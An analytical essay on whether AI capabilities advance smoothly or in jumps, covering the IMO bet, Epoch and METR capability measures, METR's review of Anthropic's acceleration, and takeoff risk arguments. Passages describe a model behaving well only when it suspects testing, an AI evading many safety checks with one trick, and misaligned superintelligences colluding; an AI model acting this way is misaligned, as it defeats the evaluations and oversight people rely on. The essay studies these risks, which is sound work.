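Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school-age mathematicians. About 8% of contestants win gold. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022) sets out the terms. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest could earn a gold medal within the contest's time limits. Christiano put the chance of this below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually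 the sixth, in one of those years.

Christiano later gave more detailed rules, which appear on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. It would have 4.5 hours for each day's three problems and get no partial credit. Its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the questions.

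In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, reaching the silver-medal standard. Experts had to translate the questions into a formal language, and the systems took two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a year later a version of Gemini read the original questions and solved five within the time limit. Olympiad coordinators graded its answers and gave it 35 points, exactly enough for gold. OpenAI claimed the same score for its own model. Neither model solved the sixth problem. The prediction market had put the chance at 45% shortly before the contest. It later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and a comment under Christiano's post says that Christiano confirmed the result.

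The two men had staked credibility on the outcome. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the same comparison would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one (0.92 ÷ 0.84). Both had thought gold unlikely, so this was a modest success for Yudkowsky.

The bet is even weaker evidence about continuity. Christiano warned beforehand that it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in automated theorem proving, so a sudden jump there wouldn't contradict his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. But he said a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that takeoff depended more on engineering effort and social conditions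 than on gradual scaling. He also expected that a gold medal would make him think powerful AI would come sooner.

The medal may not have marked a jump in mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the 2025 contest had five easy or medium problems and one "brutal" one, whereas most years have two hard problems. In May, another version of Gemini had already solved a problem from an American contest that was harder than any of those five. In an ordinary year, a system with the same ability might have solved only four problems and missed gold. Epoch AI concludes that the main advance was in reliability, since the models could submit only one proof for each problem and made no logical slips in the five they solved. Reliability matters here as it does in the 50-step arithmetic, because one bad step can ruin a long proof.

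*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* treats the result as much more significant, because general-purpose language models achieved it without tools and their methods might also improve other kinds of reasoning, a gain in generality that a math medal can't measure.

Another writer argued afterwards that the result had been on trend. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from the finding that OpenAI's o3 could complete tasks of about 20 minutes with 80% reliability. It assumes that task length then doubles every three months for nine months, which gives 160 minutes, well above the 90 minutes contestants have for each problem. A commenter objected that such calculations are easy to adjust once the answer is known. This is a good objection, because a doubling time of four months gives 95 minutes and one of seven months gives only 49.

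### Awareness of being tested

There is much less evidence about abilities that matter mainly for safety, such as a model's awareness that it is being tested. Developers have seen models write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. These remarks show that the ability exists in a recognisable but unreliable form, which makes it less likely to arrive all at once. But they are a poor measure of its growth, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

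Gradual growth in a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use could still have sudden effects. For example, a model might misbehave only when it is at least 95% sure that nobody is testing it. If it can't tell tests from ordinary use, it will never be that sure, so it will behave well everywhere. As its judgement improves, it may start to misbehave in ordinary use while still behaving well in tests, so the test results would not reveal the change.

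Deception may involve the same arithmetic as any other long task. An AI that gets past each of 50 independent safety checks 90% of the time will get past all of them about once in 200 attempts. At 95% per check it will succeed about one time in 13, and at 99% more often than not. If the AI kept trying, developers who recorded each check separately could anticipate this rise while they were still catching it almost every time. But the checks may not be independent. If one trick defeats all of them, the AI needs to learn only that trick, and developers may not see partial failures that would warn them.

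## What broad measures of AI progress show since 2023

A single test can measure AI progress only until models reach its maximum score, which took little more than a year on FrontierMath's hardest tier. To compare models released years apart, researchers combine many tests into one score or give models tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to days.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gives each AI model a single number. Epoch AI calculates it with item response theory, according to the reference notes *Epoch AI*. Examiners use the same method to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its basic form,

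expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then share a scale even if they never took the same test, provided that other models took both.

These are Epoch AI's scores for four models that led the index, with the rate of progress from each to the next.

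| Model | Date | ECI | Points a year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 15.7 |

The apparent acceleration between the last two rates comes entirely from GPT-5 scoring less than 2 points below a straight line from o1 to Astra. Fits that use all the leading models are more reliable. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of 8. A later fit, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. So on the ECI, progress sped up once, in 2024, and has continued at a roughly steady rate since.

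AI capabilities may also have jumped. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of progress. On three of them, two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Grace found the same combination of a jump and faster progress in older technologies.

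Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate because, on any one measure, other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well. It also couldn't isolate the cause of the acceleration, because developers changed several things within a few months. They let models use more computing power when answering, and they relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

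The 2024 acceleration is poor evidence of a research feedback loop, since it came before AI could do much to help researchers. It may also be temporary, because the computing power used for reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than the total used for training. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold. After five years it would make up 98% of the total, and from then on it could grow no faster than the total.

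### Task length and hacking

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR gives each model tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to its success rate. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve has the form

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^b,

where b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, METR reads a stricter 80% horizon off the same curve. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

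GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released less than two and a half years later, had a horizon of 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated how long the horizon takes to double, using different starting dates.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
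| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

If the trend were a steady exponential, all three starting dates would give about the same doubling time. Later dates give shorter times, which suggests that the slope changed or that the curve has been bending upward for years. The 89-day figure may be slightly too short, because METR corrected its method in March 2026 and the correction cut some recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a month of progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later put the doubling time for the 80% horizon at 4.2 months.

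METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert, only 31 of those tasks would take a person eight hours or more, even after METR more than doubled the number. If a model completes 20 of the 31 and the tasks are independent, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%. With b at 1, the horizon is proportional to the odds of success, so the highest plausible horizon is nearly five times the lowest. At 89 days per doubling, that gap equals more than six months of progress.

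METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". If time horizons had kept doubling every 89 days after Opus 4.6, they would have reached about 19 hours by then, so this result doesn't show whether Mythos was on trend or far above it. By 20 November, METR was describing the abilities useful for AI research as rising rapidly and getting harder to measure.

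The UK institute tracks AI hacking ability separately. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it reported that models from that spring had exceeded both trends it had estimated earlier. This could be a jump or the start of a third, steeper trend, and there are too few models to tell which. Hacking is also much narrower than the range of skills the ECI measures, so a sudden gain is less likely to average out.

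### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR found the best evidence of a more recent acceleration inside Anthropic. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October.

According to a list quoted by thezvi, the information Anthropic gave METR included scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently the company trains them, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though some especially sensitive subjects were off limits. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

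The main figure uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly internal. Few models and tests link the two sets of data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ones.

METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

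Overall, METR concluded more cautiously that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most staff on the project came to this view, though some disagreement remained.

The 1.9-fold acceleration may be overstated because the baseline may be too low. METR's list of limitations, translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. If a more typical rate would have been a quarter higher, the acceleration would be about 1.5-fold. AECI also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement in AI research as a whole. But METR saw signs that some growth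 rates had risen further very recently, and that AECI had sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI, though Infobae notes that this figure is very uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the company would progress at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would make it roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is compatible with Anthropic's position in August, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports was that AI made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

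The 80% figure applies only to the current acceleration. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the same reference notes, Anthropic still attributed the upward bend in its index to advances by human researchers in the spring. The research feedback loop therefore explains the start of the acceleration less well than its continuation.

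Employees reported much larger effects. Those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. Even if accurate, the figure would be consistent with progress only doubling. In the growth equation, with λ at 0.6 and labour and chips mattering equally, twelve times as much labour makes progress 12^0.3, or about 2.1, times as fast. Those values were illustrative, but they show how much a limited supply of chips could reduce the effect.

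### The redactions and the replies

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which depended on the redacted material. Some of the evidence METR saw was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to make sense of it as a whole.

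Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's analysis "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

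McCandlish has a point about rivals, but the company that decides what is too dangerous to publish also has commercial reasons for secrecy. A separate agreement from October somewhat limits that power. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions to what they publish, and METR can question those redactions in public.

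The result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends so much on computing power. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result surprised thezvi less, because Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in September.

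### A step at Claude Mythos or a faster pace

Before METR's report, a sceptic could attribute the evidence of above-trend progress to a single good AI model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored only about 1 point above the line, within the usual scatter.

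When there has been a single advance, the estimated acceleration depends heavily on where an analyst starts the new trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* starts it at Claude Opus 4.5 and gets a rate 1.86 times the old one. Starting one model later, at Opus 4.6, raises that to 4.28 times. The larger figure covers only the two months before Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence of a lasting rate.

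Mythos Preview may also look like a jump only because progress is measured against calendar time. It reportedly belonged to a new class of models, larger than the Opus class and about five times as expensive to use. If Anthropic brought forward a big increase in computing power, the model could have arrived months early but still be on trend for its size. The company couldn't repeat such an increase every few months, and the weaker result for Opus 4.7 fits this explanation.

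After a single jump, the gap above the old line would stay constant, while a faster pace would make it widen. The table shows how many points above the old line Anthropic's best model would be in each case, based on the company's old rate.

| | One jump in April, then the old rate | 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 0 | 4 |
| April 2026 | 5.8 | 6 |
| October 2026 | 5.8 | 12 |

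In April it was almost impossible to tell the two possibilities apart from Mythos Preview alone. Opus 4.6 had been close to the old trend line only two months earlier, in February, which favoured a jump. By October the difference should have been obvious, but anyone who looked only at released models lacked the most useful measurements.

Anthropic had trained three unreleased models by then. According to The Indian Express, training ended in July for the one code-named Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4. thezvi accepts that the released models alone could support the view that progress made a single jump at Mythos, but argues that nobody can maintain this view once the internal models are included. Adding the newest of these raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, to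 1.9 times.

That change matters because a single jump at Mythos could explain nearly all of the 1.7 but would less easily explain 1.9. If an analyst fits a straight line to evenly spaced readings over a year with one 5.8-point jump in the middle, the line is about 1.6 times as steep as the old trend, because the fit spreads the jump over the whole year. METR's interval still includes 1.6, so a single jump is not ruled out.

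Model 2 is weak evidence of a faster pace. It was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it showed no jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* equates the 1.5-point gap to about a month of progress. thezvi suspects the index understates Model 2's abilities, because Anthropic built it for internal research and may not have given it a wide range of general skills. Even so, Models 3 and 4 presumably did most to raise the estimate.

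The most likely account combines the two explanations, with a jump of about five months at Mythos Preview and then progress faster than the old rate. A steadily faster pace since October 2025 doesn't fit the February reading, and a jump alone doesn't fit METR's central estimate for October. But this account relies heavily on two or three models that almost nobody outside Anthropic can test.

### Why the public index looks steadier

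The pace of progress on the public ECI has not come close to doubling a second time. If the whole frontier had sped up 1.9-fold in October 2025, the top score should have risen from GPT-5's 150 to about 177 by September 2026. It actually reached 167, close to the 165 expected at a steady 14 points a year.

This is partly because the ECI records the best model from any company. Suppose company A scores 140 and gains 10 points a year, while company B scores 130 and gains 10 points a year at first, then 20. The top score keeps rising by 10 points a year until B catches up, one year after it sped up. If Anthropic began behind the frontier and caught up, AECI would show an acceleration that the ECI would not.

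Combining companies can also create an acceleration that none of them experienced. In the same example, the top score starts rising by 20 points a year once B overtakes A, although neither company changes its pace at that point. Revenue shows a similar effect. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

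The public index also lags behind progress inside the laboratories. Models that finished training between July and October could hardly affect a trend fitted to data ending on 1 September, even if their developer had planned to release them. If Models 3 and 4 are as strong as METR's estimate implies, the public index should start rising faster once models of that quality go on sale. If it doesn't, Anthropic was probably catching up or doing especially well on its own tests.

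### How benchmarks can hide a jump

Broad measures of AI progress may be smoother than the progress behind them. Developers can see which scores have fallen behind and put more people and computing power into those areas, while a company well ahead on a popular test has less reason to keep working on it. This evens out progress on whatever people measure. The timing of releases can also smooth these measures, because a company that makes two large gains in one month may release them six months apart.

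If scores rise smoothly because people work to raise them, their smoothness is not evidence that abilities nobody is working on will also improve smoothly. A smooth ECI therefore supports Christiano's claim about usefulness much more strongly than it supports the expectation that deception will emerge gradually.

Tests also have ceilings. In an index of five tests with difficulties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and with a set to 1 in the formula for the expected score, a model whose ability rose from 2 to 4 would gain 33 percentage points on average. A rise from 8 to 10 would add only 1.3 points, which a few faulty questions could hide. A model that jumped to 10 would therefore look much like one that had reached 8, until somebody wrote harder tests.

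According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, most of the tests in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less certain. When researchers replace easy tests with harder ones, they have to link the old scale to the new one using models tested on both sets. An error in that link can create a false jump in measured progress or hide a real one.

Averaging smooths the index further. Scores can also rise smoothly without an equal rise in usefulness. METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark.

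To distinguish a sudden jump from fast but continuous progress, a developer would have to test its best internal model every month on a fixed set of tests hard enough that scores stay well below the maximum. It would have to publish the dates and the computing power used, so that outsiders could also check for a burst of spending.

Even two or three more well-spaced AECI scores for Anthropic would help show whether its faster pace will last. If the company continues at 1.9 times its earlier pace, its best model should be about 18 points above the earlier trend line by April 2027. If it has just had a run of good models and returns to its earlier pace, the gap should stay near 12 points.

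## Which predictions depend on continuity and which on a jump

More AECI scores would help predict when superintelligence will arrive, but they would be of little use in predicting whether people could recover from a failed attempt to control it, because that prediction rests on different assumptions.

We can test whether a prediction depends on an assumption by supposing that assumption is false, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the prediction still follows. The table gives the results for eight common predictions.

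| Prediction | What it needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reach a milestone by a date read off a trend | A steady slope and a known link between the measure and the milestone | The date moves, or there is no date to give |
| Weaker systems will give early warning of a dangerous ability | Continuity in that ability, time to react, and people who can see the system | The danger comes unannounced or too fast |
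| People get only one attempt at aligning AI that could kill everyone | A failure that nobody can undo, but no jump | People can try again |
| Lessons from weaker AI will be nearly worthless | A jump, or a sharp change in what AI has the opportunity to do | Some lessons carry over, though perhaps too few |
| One actor gains a decisive strategic advantage | A jump, or fast progress that rivals are slow to copy | Rivals stay close enough to resist |
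| World output grows very fast before superintelligence | Useful intermediate AI and quick adoption | Superintelligence arrives in a fairly normal economy |
| People gradually lose influence as AI replaces them | Wide adoption, but no jump | The loss stalls or takes much longer |
| Regular safety tests catch dangers in time | A limit on how much AI changes between tests | A model passes the danger level unseen |

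### Dates read off a trend

A forecaster who extends a trend to a future date assumes that its slope will stay the same, so one who has ruled out jumps may still be badly wrong about the 2030s. Suppose the current trend puts one milestone two years away and another ten years away. A single jump worth a year of progress would put them one and nine years away, while a doubling of the slope would put them one and five years away. The jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, but a change of slope shifts distant milestones the most.

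The forecast also needs a known link between the measure and the milestone. The AI Futures Project stopped relying on task length partly because nobody knew what length would correspond to an Automated Coder. Even if we knew exactly what ECI score the best model will have in 2028, we still might not know whether that model could run a laboratory.

Kulveit values continuity assumptions because they imply intermediate systems. In the comments under *Continuity Assumptions*, he wrote that they mostly don't provide strong predictions about when AGI will arrive. Inferring intermediate systems is much safer than predicting dates, since a person can be confident that AI will pass through every level of ability without knowing when it will reach any of them.

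### What early warning needs

Intermediate systems give warning only if they have a recognisably poor version of the dangerous ability itself. A smooth average doesn't guarantee that. People also need time to respond, and how much they need depends on how fast the ability grows:

gain before anyone responds = rate of gain × (time between tests + time to respond).

The warning works if this gain is smaller than the safety margin, which is the gap between the level that triggers an alarm in tests and the level at which the AI is dangerous.

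A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Continuity Assumptions* suggested using *Lipschitz continuity*, which means that a curve's slope never exceeds some fixed limit. This is a stricter condition than having no jumps, and anyone who relies on regular tests needs it.

In the earlier automated research example, AI gained one unit of ability a year before automation and twelve units a year afterwards. If the safety margin is half a unit, a company has six months at the old pace to notice a problem and fix it. Quarterly tests would leave at least three of those months for the fix. At the new pace the company has about 15 days to do both, so quarterly tests would be far too infrequent.

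This calculation underlies Kulveit's exchange with a commenter about a 24-hour takeoff. The commenter saw no practical difference between a true jump and a smooth climb from preschool level to superintelligence in 24 hours. The commenter thought a two-year climb would hardly be better, because people would probably waste the time, but that thirty years would be "a different game".

Kulveit gave two answers. The first was that a system that learned so fast would probably have had predecessors that also learned fast and could apply what they learned widely, so the world would already look different. That doesn't apply to the commenter's example of an algorithm invented tomorrow, so only the second answer remains, that the developer can stop the training run. Kulveit thought sensible developers would build oversight fast enough to do this, and might come to see it as in their own interest.

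Suppose tests run automatically every hour and training stops if a score passes a set limit. If ability rises evenly over the 24 hours, the system covers only about 4% of the distance to superintelligence between tests, so the developer could halt it somewhere near the level of an older child or an ordinary adult. If the first test comes when the run ends, the developer learns of the rise too late to stop it. Neither arrangement would stop a true jump. Kulveit is therefore right that a fast continuous rise differs from a jump, but the difference helps only a developer who set automatic limits beforehand and whose tests the system can't fool.

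The commenter actually expected something less extreme, in which researchers would assemble the pieces of a new algorithm over time and it would then go from preschool level to superintelligence in perhaps a year or two. The commenter thought this would make little difference either, because the safety problems would have no easy solutions and competition would rule out a pause. Kulveit saw a decent chance of stopping at or before human level, because AI might frighten people, by learning to manipulate them or in some other way, before it became fully general. Companies might also feel less pressure to go further if narrower AI services were already bringing large economic benefits.

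Weaker systems have since frightened people, as Christiano's lectures in Toronto show. But the hope about narrower services looks doubtful, because revenue from today's models also pays for training the next ones. Whether fear can hold back several competing companies at once is a political question that we can't answer from the shape of the curve.

Another commenter said that a continuous change is equivalent to a jump once it happens faster than people can observe, decide and act. This test is useful because the same curve can be continuous for one group and a jump for another. An engineer watching a training run may be able to respond within minutes, while a legislature may need two years and usually hears about a model only when the company releases it or chooses to describe it.

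Even when everyone has time, a further difficulty is that a continuous process can have very different outcomes from nearly identical starting points, as one reader pointed out. For example, two balls released a millimetre either side of a ridge roll into different valleys. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models repeatedly, the runs split into two groups. If honesty in AI systems works this way, one model's good behaviour is weaker evidence about its successor than their nearly equal scores suggest.

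### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022) sets out dozens of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. The third is that people must align AI correctly on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system intelligent enough to be lethal if something goes wrong. He accepts that people can gather information from weaker systems beforehand.

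Kulveit replied that for 13 of these points, a jump is either the whole problem or a large part of what makes it so hard: points 3, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 12, 13, 26, 30, 31, 34 and 35. He thought that if progress is continuous, these disaster scenarios become less likely and different ones take their place.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that many of the points need only a smooth crossing of some threshold. The table sets out the disagreement by subject. The last row extends the commenter's reasoning to two points the commenter did not discuss.

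| Points | Roughly what Yudkowsky claims | How it could be true without a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Alignment must succeed on the first critical try | AI that could kill everyone still has to arrive at some point |
| 5, 6, 7 | Weak AI cannot end the danger, because that takes a drastic act that only dangerous AI could perform | AI could become lethal before it becomes able to perform the act |
| 10, 11, 12, 13 | Safety lessons from harmless systems will not carry over to lethal ones | A lethal system has options that no system had during training |
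| 26, 30, 31 | Inspecting an AI or its plans will not be enough | People could lose the ability to understand AI before it becomes lethal |
| 34, 35 | People cannot rely on superintelligences to keep one another in check | AI systems could get better at cooperating with one another little by little |

If AI improves smoothly, the order in which it reaches dangerous and protective abilities matters a great deal. Suppose that ability rises by one unit a month, that AI can kill everyone once it reaches 10, and that it can protect everyone once it reaches 12. For two months, AI could kill everyone but could not yet protect them. If the thresholds are swapped, careful developers have two months to put defences in place before any AI is that dangerous. A single jump from 9 to 13 would cross both thresholds at once, so their order would hardly matter. Smooth progress therefore gives people more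 opportunity to protect themselves only if the protective threshold comes first.

Kulveit questioned whether "able to kill everyone" is a fixed level of ability. He compared it to owning everything in an economy, which can grow enormously without any one person coming to own all of it. Similarly, AI could become far more capable without any single system being able to defeat the rest of the world. On this view, the ability needed to kill everyone rises as defences improve, which again raises the question of whether defence can keep pace with attack.

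In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), Yudkowsky denied that his claim "you only get one try" requires a sudden takeoff. He meant that a sufficiently bad failure would leave nobody to try again. He complained that people keep taking it to mean that superintelligence would win instantly, or that nobody can learn anything from earlier systems.

His examples are failures by careful organisations. In 1982 engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to look after its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive the updates the engineers had planned to use to fix mistakes. Another probe, Mars Observer, flew for 330 days and went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked slowly into its pipes during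 the flight and exploded only when the engine restarted.

The failure of the Maginot Line, France's chain of border forts, shows most directly that a continuous process can still move too fast to adapt to. French generals expected the Ardennes forest to delay an invading army for at least three days, long enough to bring up troops. In 1940 the German army got through too quickly for that. The invasion was physically continuous, with battalions crossing the border one after another, but France couldn't learn from the first battalion what was wrong with its defences and rebuild them before the next one came.

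Yudkowsky also explained why practice on weaker AI might mislead. A person who looks after ten dollars honestly may still steal a billion, because she can tell when stealing is worth it. Experiments that are safe to run therefore differ from the situation that matters. This argument doesn't depend on a jump in ability either, but it does depend on the system being able to tell the two situations apart.

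The examples show that a gradual process can end in an irreversible failure, but they are poor evidence about how likely that is with AI. One reader pointed out that the German army also had only one attempt to get past the Maginot Line, and its plan worked.

*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a criticism by Clara Collier. She thinks the claim that humanity gets one shot depends on an unstated assumption that present AI is so unlike AI after an intelligence explosion that work done now is irrelevant. She writes that most people in the field expect enough continuity to do useful work at an acceptably low risk of disaster. Her criticism is too strong, because people could learn a lot from weaker systems and still have only one attempt at the lethal one. It works much better against the view that failure is nearly certain, which does require believing that those lessons will fall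 well short.

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay came to the same view, that the two sides disagree about how much carries over from one system to the next. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks put it in terms of a series of levels. At each level of AI ability there is some chance of a catastrophe that nobody can reverse, and what people learn at earlier levels affects that chance. The series ends with a catastrophe or with AI that can handle the problem from then on. If pᵢ is the chance of catastrophe at level i, then

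chance of avoiding catastrophe = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Suppose there are ten levels and the chance of catastrophe at the first is 5%.

| How the chance changes at each later level | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Falls by a third, because lessons carry over well | 14% |
| Stays at 5% | 40% |
| Rises by a quarter, because the systems get harder to control faster than people learn | 85% |

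All three cases have the same number of steps and the same starting risk, and none contains a jump in ability. Together they cover most of the range between the field's optimists and its pessimists. If one advance skipped the intermediate levels of ability, people would have no chance to learn from them, so a jump would strengthen the pessimists' case, though their case doesn't depend on one.

It may not be clear which attempt is the critical one. A commenter who expects people to hand safety research over to AI listed three candidates: the handover as a whole, the first moment when AI systems could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence that those systems eventually build. If capabilities jump, the three might fall on the same day. Otherwise they could be months or years apart, and developers might pass the first without recognising it.

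Another commenter framed the dispute as a comparison between how fast a system drifts off course and how fast people can correct it. Viking 1's engineers lost all means of correction, nobody detected the leak on Mars Observer, and France misjudged both speeds. This framing seems more helpful than arguing about the phrase "one try" because it focuses on things developers can measure and improve, such as how quickly they detect bad behaviour and whether they can still shut a system down.

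### One actor's decisive strategic advantage

AI Impacts says that a large discontinuity is arguably necessary for either a decisive strategic advantage or a single, all-important moment when somebody deploys AI. It infers that the less likely such a discontinuity is, the less important it is to plan for either.

Kokotajlo had already challenged the first part in 2019, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted, for the sake of argument, a view he attributed to Christiano, that the arrival of advanced AI will resemble the industrial revolution but happen 10 to 100 times as fast. No magic invention put one country centuries ahead during the industrial revolution, yet the countries that industrialised first could overpower many that hadn't.

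Suppose a 30-year lead in technology was enough in the nineteenth century. If progress is ten times as fast, a three-year lead gives the same advantage, and if it is a hundred times as fast, a lead of less than four months does. Keeping an industrial technology secret for 30 years was close to impossible, but a company could plausibly keep its best AI to itself for four months.

The weak point of this argument is that imitation might speed up as well. If AI lets rivals work out the leader's methods a hundred times as fast as nineteenth-century engineers could, the leader is no better off than before. Theft could close the gap even faster, because a thief who copies a finished model gets all of its abilities at once. But a copied model needs many chips to be of much use, and chips take longer to acquire. Overall, AI Impacts' claim seems too strong. A large jump would be one way to get a decisive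 advantage, but a modest lead combined with very fast progress and good security could be another.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questions whether the leader could use such an advantage. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest will be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then to protect people against engineered diseases. He also imagines defenses closer to science fiction: tiny air filters inside the body, and a system that goes straight from discovering a new disease to adjusting people's immune systems against it.

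This is a good reply to scenarios in which attackers have miraculous technology while everyone else lives much as people did in 2025. But it also depends on no developer suddenly pulling far ahead of the others. If the leader's AI is the equivalent of 30 years ahead, its nearest rival may not know what to defend against. Unlike attackers, defenders also need permission to enter people's buildings.

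Buterin's argument also assumes that the second-strongest AI is on people's side. Yudkowsky thinks several misaligned superintelligences would reach an agreement with one another, and that they could gain more from it if they didn't spare the Earth. A small gap between developers protects people from one another much more reliably than it protects them from AI that nobody controls.

### Economic growth before superintelligence

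The prediction that the economy will boom before superintelligence arrives depends on AI of intermediate ability coming first and on businesses adopting it in time. Suppose AI that can do half of all office work appears three years before superintelligence, but firms take five years to reorganise around it. The economy will then look fairly normal when superintelligence arrives, even if AI ability rose without any jumps. If the gap is 15 years instead, firms have plenty of time to reorganise, and the boom comes first.

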